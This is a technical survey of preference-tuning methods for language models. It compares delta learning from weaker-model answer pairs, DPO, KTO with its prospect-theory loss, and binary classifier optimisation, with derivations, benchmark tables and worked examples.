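The best of the three cheap datasets matched the Tülu 3 data, but its chosen answers came from a model about as good as the starting model. In each of the other two, the chosen answers came from a clearly weaker model, and training on them still produced gains. The result also held for a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose average rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its developers' preference data.

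Model size was a fairly accurate label. It matched GPT-4o's labels on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers did not raise the average, giving 62.9 compared with 63.4 from size alone.

But a larger model can be worse in some respects. Qwen 3B resisted 57.6% of attempts to trick it into unsafe answers, while Qwen 1.5B resisted 71.1%. Training on pairs of their answers cut the starting model's resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%. Training on the Tülu 3 data also cut it, to 79.1%, so the prompts probably explain part of the drop. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from the larger model's lower resistance.

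### Why two poor teachers can point the right way

The paper proves that this kind of learning can work in a much simpler setting, logistic regression with two labels. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the correct label is 1 if $\langle \theta^*, x \rangle \geq 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is a fixed direction. A model is another direction, $\theta$. Its error rate is the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ divided by $\pi$, so a model perpendicular to $\theta^*$ is correct half the time.

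Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label every input. Training raises the log-probability of the first teacher's label and lowers that of the second teacher's. For a single input, the student moves in proportion to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$, which is zero if the teachers agree. Averaged over all inputs, the movement is proportional to

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

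Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the two teachers and $\theta^*$. The movement's component along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, however poor both are. The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors, which do most harm if they line up with the student's errors. This is unlikely in high dimensions, where two random directions are almost at right angles.

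For example, Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, a student that is right 80% of the time can improve by learning from at least 90% of teacher pairs in which one teacher is right 70% of the time and the other 60%.

However, the improvement may be tiny. If the errors of all three models are at right angles to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. It falls back to 80% after roughly twice as much training, and to 57%, below both teachers, with unlimited training. The proof explains why the direction can be right, but not why the gains in language models are so large. One possible reason is that two models from the same family share many errors, which cancel in the subtraction, while the differences between them, including style, remain.

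### The case for good chosen answers

Pan and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion with the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and varied the chosen and rejected answers separately. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for UltraFeedback prompts. The starting model scored 12.7.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
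|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while replacing a high-ranked rejected answer with the worst one added only 2.9. But with the rejected answer fixed, a better chosen answer also widens the gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues ran another test with the gap held nearly constant. Better chosen answers raised the win rate from 24.3 to 33.0 when the gap was wide and from 21.3 to 28.4 when it was narrow. Both gains are larger than those from widening the gap alone.

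They also have a theoretical argument, based on a form of online DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current policy writes a new rejected answer at every step. For answers drawn from the policy itself, the gradient's downward push on the rejected answer averages out to nothing if every pair has the same weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

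The probabilities always add up to one, so their sum cannot change. At the start of training, when every weight is one half, what remains is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, multiplied by $\beta/2$. Allowing for small differences in weight adds a penalty for drift:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \Big( -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big).$$

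The approximation works only while the implicit margins are small and the weights therefore stay close to one half.

Pan and colleagues tested the prediction using the best UltraFeedback answers as the chosen ones. The table also includes a row from their earlier experiment, which paired the same chosen answers with the worst ones. The benchmarks are MMLU (knowledge), IFEval (instruction following), TruthfulQA (truthfulness) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

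| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO against the policy's own answers | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO against the worst answers | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

The two middle rows are close, as the theory predicts. But DPO against the worst answers beat supervised fine-tuning on every benchmark, and by 3 to 5 points on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA. So the rejected answers did help, mainly on benchmarks other than the one Pan and colleagues use for most of their comparison.

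### Do the findings conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because their rejected answers come from different models. If the policy generates the rejected answers, the pairs only show how the chosen answers differ from the policy's own, so the policy learns nothing useful from chosen answers that are no better. If a separate, weaker model generates them, the difference within each pair is useful even when the chosen answers are mediocre.

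Pan and colleagues' density-ratio theorem gives the same result. Suppose answers differ only in being right or wrong, and beta is 1. The trained policy's odds of being right then equal the reference model's odds times those of the model that wrote the chosen answers, divided by those of the model that wrote the rejected ones. If the reference model is right 60% of the time, the chosen answers 50% and the rejected answers 30%, the odds are 1.5 × 1 ÷ 0.43, or 3.5, and the policy is right 78% of the time. If the rejected answers come from the reference model instead, its odds cancel and the policy is right only 50% of the time. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect DPO to produce answers much better than the chosen ones. That fits the second case, but their theorem does not imply it in general.

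Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answers still matters, but that raising it adds little once the answers come from a model about as good as the starting model. They made datasets from all 21 pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the gap between the two models' GPT-4o ratings widened, and levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on the five-point scale. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the starting model, helped less than their gap would predict.

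Training on two datasets made the starting model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers and the 32B or the 14B model wrote the rejected ones. Both answers in each pair became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest this is especially harmful when even the rejected answer is much better than what the trained model would write, because training then discourages good behaviour.

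The papers disagree about whether better chosen answers keep helping above the threshold, perhaps partly because they measured different things. When Pan and colleagues improved the chosen answers from low to best, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 10.7 points, but GSM8K and IFEval rose by only about one point each. An average over eleven benchmarks, such as the one Geng and colleagues used, would show a smaller effect than AlpacaEval alone. Pan and colleagues also ranked the answers against each other rather than against the starting model's own, so some of their gains may come from crossing the threshold. A developer who has excellent answers should use them as the chosen ones. The size method is most useful when no such answers are available or when imitating them no longer helps.

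### Later recipes and tests

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an example of the second situation. Its reasoning model had already learned from many worked solutions, and further fine-tuning on solutions by Qwen3 32B made it worse. The developers paired these solutions with ones by the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B and used DPO on 200,000 prompts, which improved the model on a wide range of benchmarks. They also had a practical reason to avoid a recipe like Tülu 3's: it needs answers from many models, and few open models revealed their full reasoning. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, they combined pairs labelled by model size with pairs labelled by a judge and found that the two kinds complemented each other.

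In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on mathematical reasoning with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Pairs with chosen answers from a 7B model and rejected answers from a 3B model, unchecked for correctness, worked about as well as pairs of correct and incorrect solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers kept the 3B model's rejected answers but took the chosen answers from stronger models, mathematics scores barely changed, but science and programming scores rose. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because a stronger chosen model also widens the quality gap between the two answers.

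Lee and colleagues also made pairs from a single model's solutions in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Every combination raised mathematics accuracy, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The gain is hard to explain when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Some of the gain may also have nothing to do with the labels, although reversing them did harm in Geng and colleagues' test.

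The size method can also make a model worse. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), pairs from the 7B and 3B versions of ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to use search, lowered a stronger model's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points. The paper suggests that the two versions had learned different things because they had trained on tasks of different difficulty.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) report the most critical test in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a preference dataset with answers from many models and labels from a judge, and replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, one larger and one smaller. The original data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT by 4.8 points, whereas the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did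 worse with single-pair data than with the original.

Their explanation is that the policy can learn to recognise which model wrote an answer without learning what makes it better. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as a bulleted list, in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller model in a share $p_r$. Guessing the label from this feature alone then succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert.$$

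With shares of 80% and 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time, however many pairs are collected. The larger model's answer is always the chosen one, so a policy that can tell which model wrote each answer can fit every label, and the best margin is again infinite. If the policy could detect only quality, GPT-4o's 80.5% agreement with the size labels would imply a best margin of about 1.4.

One such clue in the data was length. The larger model's answer was longer in 82% of the pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Length may partly explain why Geng and colleagues got better results, since the chosen answers in their best dataset were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. It cannot be the whole explanation, because pairs of OLMo 2 models with almost no difference in length also did poorly. Formatting was another clue. For one pair of models, a classifier that saw only formatting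 could perfectly separate chosen from rejected answers on mathematics prompts.

Curci and colleagues drew the answers from nine models, which they ranked by benchmark results, so that no single style marked the chosen answer. Compared with single pairs, this increased the average gain for three of four trained models, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B. The gains were still well below those from the judge-labelled data. The researchers did not directly test whether removing the style clues restored performance.

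## KTO: learning from single answers marked good or bad

KTO needs only one answer at a time. It compares that answer's log-ratio with a reference point, an estimate of how far the policy has moved overall, whereas DPO compares the log-ratios of two answers to the same prompt. Training is meant to raise the log-ratios of good answers above the reference point and lower those of bad answers below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues based the method on prospect theory, an account of how people value uncertain outcomes that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and expanded in 1992.

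### What KTO takes from prospect theory

A gamble with an 80% chance of 100 dollars and a 20% chance of nothing is worth 80 dollars on average, but someone may still prefer 60 dollars for certain. Prospect theory explains such choices with a value function, which turns an amount of money $z$ into the value a person attaches to it:

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

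The constants are medians that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's responses to gambles. People judge amounts as gains or losses relative to a reference point, $z_0$. The exponent produces diminishing sensitivity, so gaining 200 dollars has a value of 106, less than twice the 57.5 for gaining 100. The factor 2.25 produces loss aversion, so losing 100 dollars has a value of −129, and offsetting it takes a gain of about 250 dollars.

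KTO replaces the money in prospect theory with an answer's log-ratio. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles, so only experiments can show whether the loss shape suggested by prospect theory is a good one.

### The loss and its reference point

The power function made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function $\sigma$, which also flattens out in both directions. With $\rho$ for an answer's log-ratio, the value of the answer is

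$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(\rho(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

and the KTO loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is the weight that goes with the answer's label. A good answer far above the reference point costs almost nothing, one at the reference point costs half its weight, and one far below costs nearly the full weight. For bad answers the order is reversed.

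In KTO, the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ replace prospect theory's loss-aversion factor. Prospect theory applies a factor of 2.25 to any outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO's weight depends only on the answer's label, whatever its current log-ratio. Both weights are 1 by default, so the default has no loss aversion.

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers. It can do for a single answer what the partner does in DPO. For the best policy, an answer's reward equals $\beta\rho$ plus the unknown term $\beta \log Z(x)$. Averaging this equation over the policy's answers and subtracting the result removes the unknown term:

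$$\beta\big(\rho(x,y) - z_0(x)\big) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big].$$

The reference point is the average reward of the policy's own answers. For the sky answers at a beta of 1, that average is 1.49, so A's reward is 0.51 above it and B's is 0.49 below.

Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first answer. The estimate is the average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs:

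$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1.$$

Four mismatched log-ratios of 0.8, −0.3, 1.1 and 0.4 average to a reference point of 0.5. If the average is negative, the estimate is zero, because a KL divergence cannot be negative. The correctly matched answers would give a poor estimate, because people often chose them as clear examples of good or bad, and their log-ratios tend to be extreme.

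Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. The policy would hardly ever answer the question about the sky with a text about Paris, so the log-ratio for that pair mainly reflects how far the policy has shifted towards such text regardless of the prompt. The whole batch also shares one reference point, so the prompt-specific term no longer cancels exactly.

The reference point $z_0$ is meant to stop the policy from raising a good answer's probability in a way that also makes many other answers more likely. If that happens, $z_0$ rises and the good answer gains nothing relative to it. But training treats $z_0$ as a constant at each step, so no gradient directly discourages raising the other answers' probabilities. A higher $z_0$ only affects how strongly later examples change the policy.

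### One gradient by hand

Take a good answer with a log-ratio of 3, a reference point of 0.5, a beta of 0.1 and a weight of 1. The input to the logistic function is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25, and $\sigma(0.25)$ is 0.562, so the loss is 0.438. The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, here 0.246. Multiplying by beta gives 0.0246, the strength with which this example raises the answer's log-probability. In general, with $z = \rho - z_0$, the gradient for one example is

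$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \mp\, \lambda_y\, \beta\, \sigma(\beta z)\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

with a minus sign for good answers and a plus sign for bad ones. The table gives the strength of the push on a good answer at the same beta. The last column replaces the loss $1-\sigma$ with $-\log \sigma$, the form that DPO applies to margins.

| Log-ratio minus reference point | KTO loss | Push in KTO | Push with logarithmic loss |
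|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0.998 | 0.0002 | 0.0998 |
| −30 | 0.953 | 0.0045 | 0.0953 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0250 | 0.0500 |
| 30 | 0.047 | 0.0045 | 0.0047 |
| 60 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The KTO loss and the logarithmic loss both have almost no gradient for a good answer far above the reference point. For a good answer far below it, KTO's gradient is also close to zero, while the logarithmic loss has its largest gradient. The same holds for bad answers with "above" and "below" swapped. Log-ratios do move this far apart in practice, as they did in the translation experiment with DPO.

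At the start of training, every log-ratio and the reference point are zero, so every example has equal weight in the update. If the examples come from preference pairs split into single answers, KTO's first step has the same direction as DPO's. The methods diverge later because KTO weights each answer separately.

KTO does little to prevent likelihood displacement. With $z_0$ at zero, the combined loss is 0.925 when the log-ratios are +1 for a good answer and −2 for a bad one, and it rises only to 0.932 when they are −5 and −8. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the log-ratios of good and bad answers both fall if the learning rate is too high, but they still recommend a rate 2 to 10 times that of DPO.

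### When bad answers outnumber good ones

If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

With 1,000 good and 10,000 bad answers, setting $\lambda_U = 1$ puts $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. Each good answer then affects the update 10 to 15 times as strongly as a bad one at the same distance from the reference point, so wrongly marking an answer good does 10 to 15 times as much damage as wrongly marking one bad.

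The range comes from trial and error. A ratio of 4:3 worked best on three datasets of human feedback, and 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. Giving good answers more weight, as recommended, is the opposite of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad answers more weight where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic output.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) later also found good examples more valuable than bad ones. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, they applied KTO to a model that fills in masked tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. They removed either good or bad examples and adjusted the weights to keep the ratio at 1. Removing good examples lowered the win rate much more.

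### The experiments of 2024

Results from a simpler method had already suggested that single marks might be enough. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a version of PPO on stored answers, with a reward of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one. It did about as well as DPO on six of seven models but much worse on the largest.

The researchers then tested KTO on the same seven models, four from the Pythia family (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three from the Llama family (7 to 30 billion). The training data combined three preference datasets. DPO used the pairs, while KTO used the chosen answers as good examples and the rejected ones as bad. They call this conversion naive because a rejected answer may still be acceptable. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the texts used for supervised fine-tuning.

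After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without fine-tuning first, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models but not on the Pythia models. The Llama improvements were significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO models trained without supervised fine-tuning tended to ramble and invent further turns of the conversation, whereas KTO kept answers at about their previous length.

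The largest differences appeared after training Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, for one pass through UltraFeedback. GSM8K tests school mathematics, BBH tests a mix of reasoning tasks, and TyDiQA tests question answering in several languages. AlpacaEval 2 gives a win rate, reported here without length correction.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
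| None | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |
| KTO, logarithmic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, value function a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

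KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K but 5.3 points lower on TyDiQA. It still scored 50.0 on GSM8K when trained on only one answer from each pair, which halved the data and left no pairs.

In the ablations, KTO with the logarithmic loss still learned from single marks but scored about the same as DPO on all four tests. Most of KTO's gain therefore seems to come from the shape of its usual loss rather than from the change in data. That loss ignores good answers far below the reference point and bad ones far above it. The reference point contributed 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. Jindal and colleagues found a larger benefit, 5.3 to 9.3 points in win rate, but their reference point was the average over the batch's own answers.

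The size of the lead also depends on the settings. Doubling $\lambda_D$ cut KTO's GSM8K score to 43.0, and halving it cut the BBH score to 30.5.

Two other experiments tested unpaired data. In the first, the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers, leaving ten bad answers for every good one, and then trained Llama-7B with $\lambda_D$ set to 13.33. The model still outperformed one trained with DPO on all the pairs. In the second, they trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations with human ratings. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the reference texts 60.0% of the time after DPO, 65.2% after KTO on all answers, and 63.1% after KTO on one answer per prompt, which used 72% less data.

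On OpenAssistant, human judges preferred KTO's answers to the reference texts in 72.9% of 214 comparisons and DPO's in 62.1%. This difference was significant, but the smaller difference in GPT-4's judgments was not. Human judges and GPT-4 agreed on individual answers only about two thirds of the time.

### What later comparisons found

These results date from 2024, and later comparisons do not show a consistent winner. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's news summaries that a language-model judge preferred to the human-written ones. In the first four rows, the preference data covered only Reddit posts.

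| Data for supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 41.0 |
| Reddit | 38.3 | 51.1 |
| Reddit and news | 68.5 | 55.4 |
| News | 56.8 | 56.4 |
| News, with a larger model's summaries in both stages | 78.5 | 83.0 |

Which preference method does better depends on the fine-tuning data, and the data often matter more than the choice of loss. In the last row, the larger model's summaries served as the good answers and the original ones as the bad. Neither method did better there than supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries alone, which reached 83.4%. Training on this synthetic data also made the models' output much less varied.

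KTO did better than DPO in a recent test on agents that search the web. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 9 and 27 billion parameters on complete search sessions. Good sessions ended in an answer that the evidence supported, while bad ones included wrong answers, timeouts and needless further searching. For DPO, they paired sessions from the same pool. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, KTO raised the smaller model's accuracy from 53.5% to 57.0%, while DPO lowered it to 49.5%. KTO raised the larger model's accuracy from 65.0% to 66.5%, while DPO lowered it to 63.5%.

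The larger model's gain with KTO was three questions, and Chen and colleagues do not claim it is statistically significant. KTO also increased the smaller model's timeouts from 9.5% to 20.0%, even though timeouts were among the examples marked bad.

### Noisy and contradictory labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two explanations for KTO's success on data that came from pairs. The first is that many wrong labels have little effect on training. If the log-ratio of an answer marked good keeps falling during training, the label may be wrong, and the updates from that answer shrink to almost nothing. The proof assumes only that the gradient of the answer's log-probability stays bounded. However, updates from a correct label that is hard to learn shrink in the same way, so KTO may underfit, failing to learn real patterns in the data. The researchers suggest a lower beta and more passes through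 the data to reduce this risk. KTO also has no protection against wrong labels at the start of training, when they affect the model as strongly as right ones.

Automatic labels can be noisy too. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had language models rate the same answers ten times. Even the most consistent models gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

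The second explanation concerns judges who contradict each other. Suppose a share $p$ of them, more than half, prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, and the rest prefer $b$. DPO's best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of $a$ against $b$ by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$, which is about 58 when $p$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1. So if the reference model makes $b$ more than 58 times as likely as $a$, $b$ remains the more likely answer even though most judges prefer $a$. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO step always raises the probability of $a$ relative to $b$ if these are the only two possible answers, the weights are equal and the reference point stays fixed.

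This comparison is less favourable to KTO than it appears. DPO also raises $a$ relative to $b$, by a factor of 58, and then stops because the original objective penalises further movement. KTO has no such stopping point. The same proof implies that its loss keeps falling however far $a$ moves ahead, so a 51% majority and a unanimous vote lead to the same optimum. A similar calculation applies to single marks. If a share $q$ of users marks an answer good and $u = \beta(\rho - z_0)$, the average loss with equal weights is

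$$q\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) + (1-q)\,\sigma(u) = q + (1-2q)\,\sigma(u).$$

For any $q$ above one half, a larger $u$ lowers this loss. KTO therefore follows the majority of the marks, although the push weakens as the answer moves away from the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

*Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* proves that people's preferences between answers do not determine how much they value each answer. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt makes no difference to DPO, but if the reference point stays fixed, it changes how far each reward is above or below that point. A method that fits preferences perfectly may therefore not maximise the value people get from the answers. The proof does not establish whether KTO's value function matches what people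 value.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when answers are already marked good or bad individually, particularly if there are many more of one kind than the other. They expect DPO to do better on preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions, because KTO risks underfitting. They attribute KTO's good results to noise in public preference datasets, but this explanation is untested because their experiments did not vary the amount of noise.

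### Binary classifier optimisation

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) derives another loss for single answers marked good or bad, called BCO. It treats the policy as a classifier that predicts whether an answer is good and uses the policy's implicit reward as the classifier's score. The standard loss for such a classifier, cross-entropy, is $-\log \sigma(\hat r_\theta)$ for a good answer and $-\log \sigma(-\hat r_\theta)$ for a bad one.

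For a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, the sum of these two losses is always higher than the DPO loss. Write $a$ for the good answer's implicit reward and $b$ for minus the bad answer's, so that the margin is $a+b$. The sum is the logarithm of

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b},$$

and the DPO loss is the logarithm of the first two terms on the right. A low cross-entropy therefore guarantees a low DPO loss, and since each cross-entropy term contains only one answer, the loss can be computed without pairs.

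Jung and colleagues narrow the gap between the two losses by subtracting a constant $\delta$ from every implicit reward. For one pair, the best $\delta$ is the midpoint between the two rewards. For unpaired data, they use the midpoint between the average reward of the good answers and that of the bad ones. Unlike KTO's reference point, $\delta$ can be negative, so it falls with the rewards if both kinds of answer become less likely. The bound can still be loose. For a good answer with an implicit reward of −0.5 and a bad one with −0.8, the shift lowers the cross-entropy from 1.35 to 1.24, but the DPO loss is 0.55.

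BCO also handles contradictory marks differently from KTO. If 73% of users mark an answer good, BCO's loss is lowest when the shifted reward is 1.0, just as DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1.0 when 73% of users prefer one answer to the other. A fixed scorer always gives an answer the same mark, so neither loss reaches a minimum at a finite value.

The second part of BCO addresses good and bad marks that come from different prompts. If a chatbot writes well but programs badly, most good marks will come from writing prompts and most bad ones from programming prompts. The policy could then learn to avoid anything that looks like code. Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to estimate the probability that a prompt comes from the good set, and multiply each bad example's loss by

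$$\frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{bad} \mid x)}.$$

A bad answer gets a weight of 0.25 on a programming prompt that the model answers well with probability 0.2, and a weight of 4 on a writing prompt that it answers well with probability 0.8. This makes the two sets of prompts comparable, but bad answers count least on the prompts where the model fails most often.

Jung and colleagues compared the methods on StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B. On Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, KTO raised the win rate only about half as much as DPO did, while cross-entropy with the shift did about as well as DPO. To test training on single marks, they used UltraFeedback answers from one model at a time, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as good and anything lower as bad. KTO did not improve StableLM on two of the three datasets this produced, whereas BCO improved both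 models on all three.

In another test, most good answers came from one task and most bad answers from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of answer, KTO made StableLM worse at the task with mostly bad examples, while BCO still improved it.

The comparison may understate KTO's performance, because every method used a learning rate of 1e-6, a fifth of the rate Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend as a starting point for KTO. BCO's ablations avoid this problem. StableLM trained with plain cross-entropy won 12.2% of comparisons against GPT-3.5-turbo's answers. Its win rate was 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the prompt weights and 16.2% with both. The published version of *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the tests to four base models and to five-point ratings of answers to real users' questions.

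When one label is much more common than the other, averaging all the rewards in a batch pulls BCO's shift $\delta$ towards the larger class, as Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*. If good answers have an average reward of 2 and bad ones −2, the midpoint is 0, but the average over one good and ten bad answers is about −1.6. Good answers are then far above the reference point and affect training less than they should. Ma and colleagues avoid this by keeping a separate running average for each class.

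They also point out that bad examples often have good features, which is a problem for both KTO and BCO. In their application, one user's past writing provides the good examples and other users' writing the bad ones, so training also penalises the grammar and task knowledge common to both. Their loss subtracts an estimate of this overlap from the penalty on bad examples. The same problem can arise when a developer splits a pair of good answers and keeps only the rejected one, because no chosen answer remains to offset the penalty on their shared features.

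## Turning scores into good and bad labels for KTO

To turn scores into the good and bad marks that KTO needs, a developer has to choose a cut, the score that separates good answers from bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest marking answers above some threshold as desirable and those below it as undesirable, and giving more weight to scores of high magnitude. They do not say where the threshold should be. The labels for the four answers about the sky depend on the rule:

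| Rule | A (2.0) | B (1.0) | C (0.2) | D (−1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at 0 for all prompts | good | good | good | bad |
| Cut at this prompt's average, 0.5 | good | good | bad | bad |
| Discard scores from 0 to 1.5 | good | – | – | bad |
| Cut at 0.5, weight 1 plus distance from cut | good, 2.5 | good, 1.5 | bad, 1.3 | bad, 2.7 |

### One cut for all prompts or one for each

Suppose the model also answers an easy prompt, with scores of 3.0, 2.8, 2.5 and 2.1, and a hard one, with scores of −0.5, −1.0, −1.6 and −2.3. A fixed cut at 0 marks all four easy answers good and all four hard ones bad, so the labels reflect the difficulty of the prompt and don't identify the best answer to the hard one. KTO then lowers the probability of all four hard answers, which shifts probability to answers that nobody has scored. The problem is worse with Bradley-Terry scores because their zero point is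 arbitrary, and adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt can reverse every label for that prompt.

Such shifts don't affect a cutoff set at each prompt's average score. But unless all the scores for a prompt are equal, at least one answer will be above the average and at least one below it, regardless of their quality. The hard prompt's average is −1.35, so the answers at −0.5 and −1.0 are labeled good even if all four are wrong. Two acceptable answers to the easy prompt are labeled bad.

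The objective behind DPO and KTO, reward minus the KL penalty, has an exact cut of its own. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models*, point out that the best policy makes an answer more likely than the reference model does only if

$$r(x,y) > \beta \log Z(x).$$

This cut differs from prompt to prompt and depends on beta. For the sky answers, it is 1.86 at a beta of 0.1, 1.07 at 1 and 0.57 at 10. It approaches the average of 0.5 as beta grows, so the average is a reasonable cut for a developer who wants the policy to move only a little. At a beta of 1, answer B falls just below the cut, and its probability under the best policy drops slightly, from 25% to 23.4%.

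The ideal cut is never above the best answer the model can give, so the objective would also favour the best of four bad answers if the model had no others. But four samples can miss the model's better answers. If a model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, four samples will all be wrong 81% of the time. A cut at their average score then labels a wrong solution good, even though the model can produce a correct one.

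### A median cut on image scores

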